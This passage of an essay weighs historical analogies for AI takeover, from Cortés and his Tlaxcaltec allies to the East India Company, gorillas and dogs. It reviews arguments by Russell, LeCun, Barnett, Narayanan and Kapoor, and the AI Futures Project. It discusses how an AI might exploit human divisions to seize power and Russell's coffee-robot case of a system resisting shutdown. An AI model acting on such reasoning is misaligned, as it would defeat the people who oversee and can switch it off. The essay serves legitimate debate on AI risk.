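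After five victories the newcomer has 3.7 and the remaining rivals have 5 between them, so they could still stop it by uniting. After six it has 4.2 and they have 4, so uniting would no longer be enough. The numbers are invented and ignore losses in battle, but the newcomer only has to be stronger than its next opponent, provided the others don't unite in time.

Historians agree that allies were important, and give the Spaniards less of the credit. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall denies that a few vastly outnumbered Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. According to Kirkus Reviews, he estimates that for every Spaniard who fought the Aztecs, 200 native soldiers did too. HistoryNet reports that he considers Cortés a "mediocre captain" who survived a civil war among indigenous peoples.

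The most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztec Empire for decades. The Tlaxcaltecs fought the Spaniards at first, then joined them with tens of thousands of warriors. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo explains why the alliance seemed worthwhile. Powerful Mesoamerican cities usually taxed the places they defeated without trying to run them, whereas Spain was beginning to impose direct rule. Tlaxcala kept some autonomy for the rest of the century, but under a kind of empire it had not expected.

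Smallpox also helped the Spaniards. It reached the Aztec capital in 1520, after the Aztecs had expelled Cortés and before he returned to besiege the city. *500 years ago, another epidemic swept Mexico* (Verza, 2020) describes survivors who were too frightened to move the dead and pulled down houses on top of the bodies. Historians disagree about the scale of the epidemic. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1994) responds to Francis Brooks's claim that it was mild. McCaa's outline *Smallpox and catastrophe* calls it devastating, though less severe than later epidemics in the 1540s and 1570s.

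If smallpox decided the war in Mexico, the conquest is evidence about immunity more than about strategy. Smallpox can't explain Afonso's victories, since people in Asia had lived with the disease for centuries. But Afonso conquered much less territory. He took ports and forts, sometimes with local help, and he failed to capture Aden in 1513.

Any estimate of how often small forces succeed must also count the expeditions that failed. When someone asked Kokotajlo about these, he guessed that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. Pánfilo de Narváez, for example, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four survived.

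The comparison applies to AI only if a system has goals of its own and a way to exploit divisions among people. The main difference is that the conquistadors arrived with their own ships and weapons, while AI systems run on computers that companies own and can turn off. Still, a government or company that fears its rivals might give an AI system more authority than it otherwise would, much as the Tlaxcaltecs took a risk on Cortés because they feared the Aztecs. The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Aztecs, so their success isn't evidence about superintelligence. If anything, it suggests that an AI system might not need to be superintelligent to take over.

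### States and corporations

The political theorist David Runciman offers a less alarming precedent in *The Handover* (2023), where he argues that people have lived for centuries with powerful artificial agents in the form of states and corporations. A company can build an airliner that no employee could build alone, outlive everyone who works there, and make decisions that match nobody's personal wishes. People have kept partial control of these agents through elections, courts and regulation, so perhaps they can do the same with AI. Runciman is more worried than this comparison suggests, particularly about what states and corporations will do once they have AI.

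Partial control can take a long time to establish. The East India Company gained the right to tax Bengal in 1765, and by the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 260,000. Parliament began regulating the company in 1773, but took over its territories only in 1858, after a huge rebellion. Parliament had power over the company throughout, because the company needed a charter to operate.

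The comparison assumes that AI systems, like organisations, have abilities and aims that differ from any individual's. But organisations act through employees, who can refuse an order, resign or tell a newspaper, and most big decisions take weeks or months. AI agents can act in seconds without involving anyone. Companies and governments that replace their staff with such agents will also become harder for people to control.

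### Designed rather than evolved

Developers train AI systems and can discard those that behave badly, whereas the Aztecs did not train the Spaniards. Developers can also reward a model for being helpful, while evolution rewarded animals for surviving and reproducing, which often harmed other animals. On this view, a dog is a better comparison for AI than a person among gorillas, because people bred dogs from dangerous predators to be friendly and obedient.

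Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers grow AI systems more than they design them. A developer chooses the training method, but training adjusts billions of numbers until the model scores well, and nobody knows in advance what tendencies will result. They compare this to the human taste for sweetness, which evolved because sugar provides energy, but which people now satisfy with sweeteners that provide almost none. A model might likewise learn to pursue something that accompanied good behaviour in training but does not accompany it later.

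Unlike evolution, developers can look for such tendencies and retrain the model, but they have to recognise the problem first. Dog breeders had thousands of years and could overpower an animal that turned on them, but developers can't count on having that much time or on being able to overpower a system much more capable than they are.

### Would a capable system seek power?

Yann LeCun thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human motives onto machines. In a 2019 article in *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate. People and chimpanzees have that drive because they evolved in competitive groups. Orangutans are also intelligent, but they live mostly alone and have little interest in dominating one another. Developers could therefore build intelligent systems without the drive.

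Russell answers that a machine could resist people without wanting to dominate them. A robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, whatever its other goals. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that resources and continued operation can be useful to a system with no hostility or wish for power. The gorilla comparison also fits this reply, since people who cleared forests wanted farmland and had no particular desire to rule over gorillas.

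This shows that LeCun's point about motives is not enough to establish safety, but it doesn't show that every capable system will seek power. Sienicki and Sienicki say that whether a system seeks power depends on the system and its constraints. A robot with a narrow task, a time limit and no way to reach its own off switch has little to gain from resisting.

LeCun also makes arguments that don't depend on motives. As Koçak and colleagues summarise them, he expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AI systems, much as spam filters block unwanted email. He also expects breakthroughs to spread so quickly that nobody gains a lasting advantage. In the calculation about conquest, the rivals would then keep up with the newcomer instead of being defeated one at a time. That would help a great deal if the assistants were reliable and did not share the faults of the systems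 they guard against.

### Barnett's objection to analogies

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, argued in 2024 that most analogies for AI risk mislead people. He accepts that analogies can explain an unfamiliar idea, but thinks people choose them for the feelings they evoke and mistake them for evidence. Someone who compares raising an AI to raising a chimpanzee, which may turn on its keeper as an adult, could equally have chosen a golden retriever. The chimpanzee comparison shows that a friendly upbringing might not be enough, but it doesn't show that failure is likely.

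Barnett would accept an analogy as evidence if someone searched for every relevant case and then counted the outcomes. A fair search would include gorillas, rats, dogs, Aztecs and the citizens of modern states, and these fared very differently. It might also include babies. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2025 that a mother and her baby were the only example he knew of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. Any percentage calculated from such a list would depend mostly on which cases the searcher included.

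His objection rules out using gorillas to estimate the probability of disaster. It is weaker against the more modest aim of using these cases to find out what the outcome depends on. Rats and gorillas differ in whether they need what people want, and mothers, unlike conquistadors, care about the weaker side. Researchers can study both factors directly in AI systems.

Barnett prefers to reason in detail about AI itself. He expects developers to shape AI systems for roles in human society, and regulators to watch these systems more closely as they become more important. That forecast may be right, but it depends on the assumption that future systems will resemble present ones in the respects that matter, which needs defending whether or not AI is compared with animals.

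### Power and tools

Narayanan and Kapoor reject comparisons with other species for another reason. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that power is what matters, and define it as the ability to change one's environment. People today have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using it.

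They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing. In their account, people would lose control of AI only if its growing capability first turned into power and that power then escaped human control. They prefer control to alignment because they think people can prevent capability from turning into power, a step that those who fear superintelligence often consider unavoidable.

The history of gorillas partly supports them. An unarmed person is no match for a gorilla, and people shared Africa with gorillas for most of human history without endangering them. Farms, guns and mines later put gorillas in danger. But gorillas could not have invented any of these, so people still needed intelligence to gain their power. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that powerful people don't have to be brilliant, because they can hire physicists. It argues that AI systems could also hire people, or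 use other AI systems.

The same essay objects that Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is true almost by definition. If people's abilities are always measured with AI's help included, every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in people. A beginner using the chess engine Stockfish could beat Magnus Carlsen, but Stockfish would be choosing all the moves. The beginner stays in charge only because Stockfish has no goals beyond the game. To show that people will stay in charge of more general systems, Narayanan and Kapoor need evidence that people can direct and stop those systems. Measuring what people and AI can do together doesn't provide it.

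The AI Futures Project doubts that control would be enough. It compares ordinary computer security, which can stop most criminals, with defending against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Spy agencies have excellent security but still worry about their own officers' loyalty, because no set of rules can reliably contain a skilled traitor. The comparison depends on the AI system being both hostile and extremely capable. If it were neither, ordinary precautions might be enough.

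### Is superintelligence a coherent idea?

Narayanan and Kapoor also call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They say nobody has defined intelligence well enough to compare species, let alone place them all on a single scale.

The AI Futures Project answers with a satirical 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses similar arguments to conclude that no machine could ever be larger than a person. A jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person, even though size is also hard to define. A 40-foot snake six inches wide is longer than a person but much thinner, and someone standing on a train is in a sense taller than the train. Similarly, Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew, even though there may be no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Einstein.

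On one definition, an agent is more capable than another if it is at least as good at every important task and much better at some. Many pairs can't be ranked this way, including people and today's AI systems, which are excellent at some tasks and poor at others. But the definition makes sense, and a future system could be more capable than people in this sense. The concept of superintelligence is therefore coherent, though this doesn't show that anyone can build it.

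Narayanan and Kapoor argue more convincingly that AI may have little room to exceed human ability in the areas that matter. They accept that machines are far better than people at chess, but attribute this to speed, which they think is rarely decisive elsewhere. In many fields, they say, chance limits how well anyone can do, and people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

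The AI Futures Project agrees that such limits exist but sees no reason for them to fall at the human level. In 1980, it says, someone might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified amateurs who did better, and teams and statistical methods improved on those amateurs' forecasts. There is no reason to expect evolution to have made people the best possible forecasters.

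*AI is Not Normal Technology* gives the example of predicting the shapes of proteins, where accuracy had stalled at around 40% before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached around 90%. The 40% figure came from other software, not from unaided people, but experts had worked on the problem for decades and were evidently still far from the highest accuracy possible.

The essay also says that evidence has already refuted the predictions about forecasting and persuasion, or soon will. Persuasion is hard to test fairly. Narayanan and Kapoor object to an experiment in which AI tried to talk people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity willingly. In a proper test, AI would have to try to persuade people to do themselves real harm, which no ethics committee should allow. Forecasting is easier to test, since researchers can ask AI systems and teams of people the same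 questions about coming elections and wait for the results.
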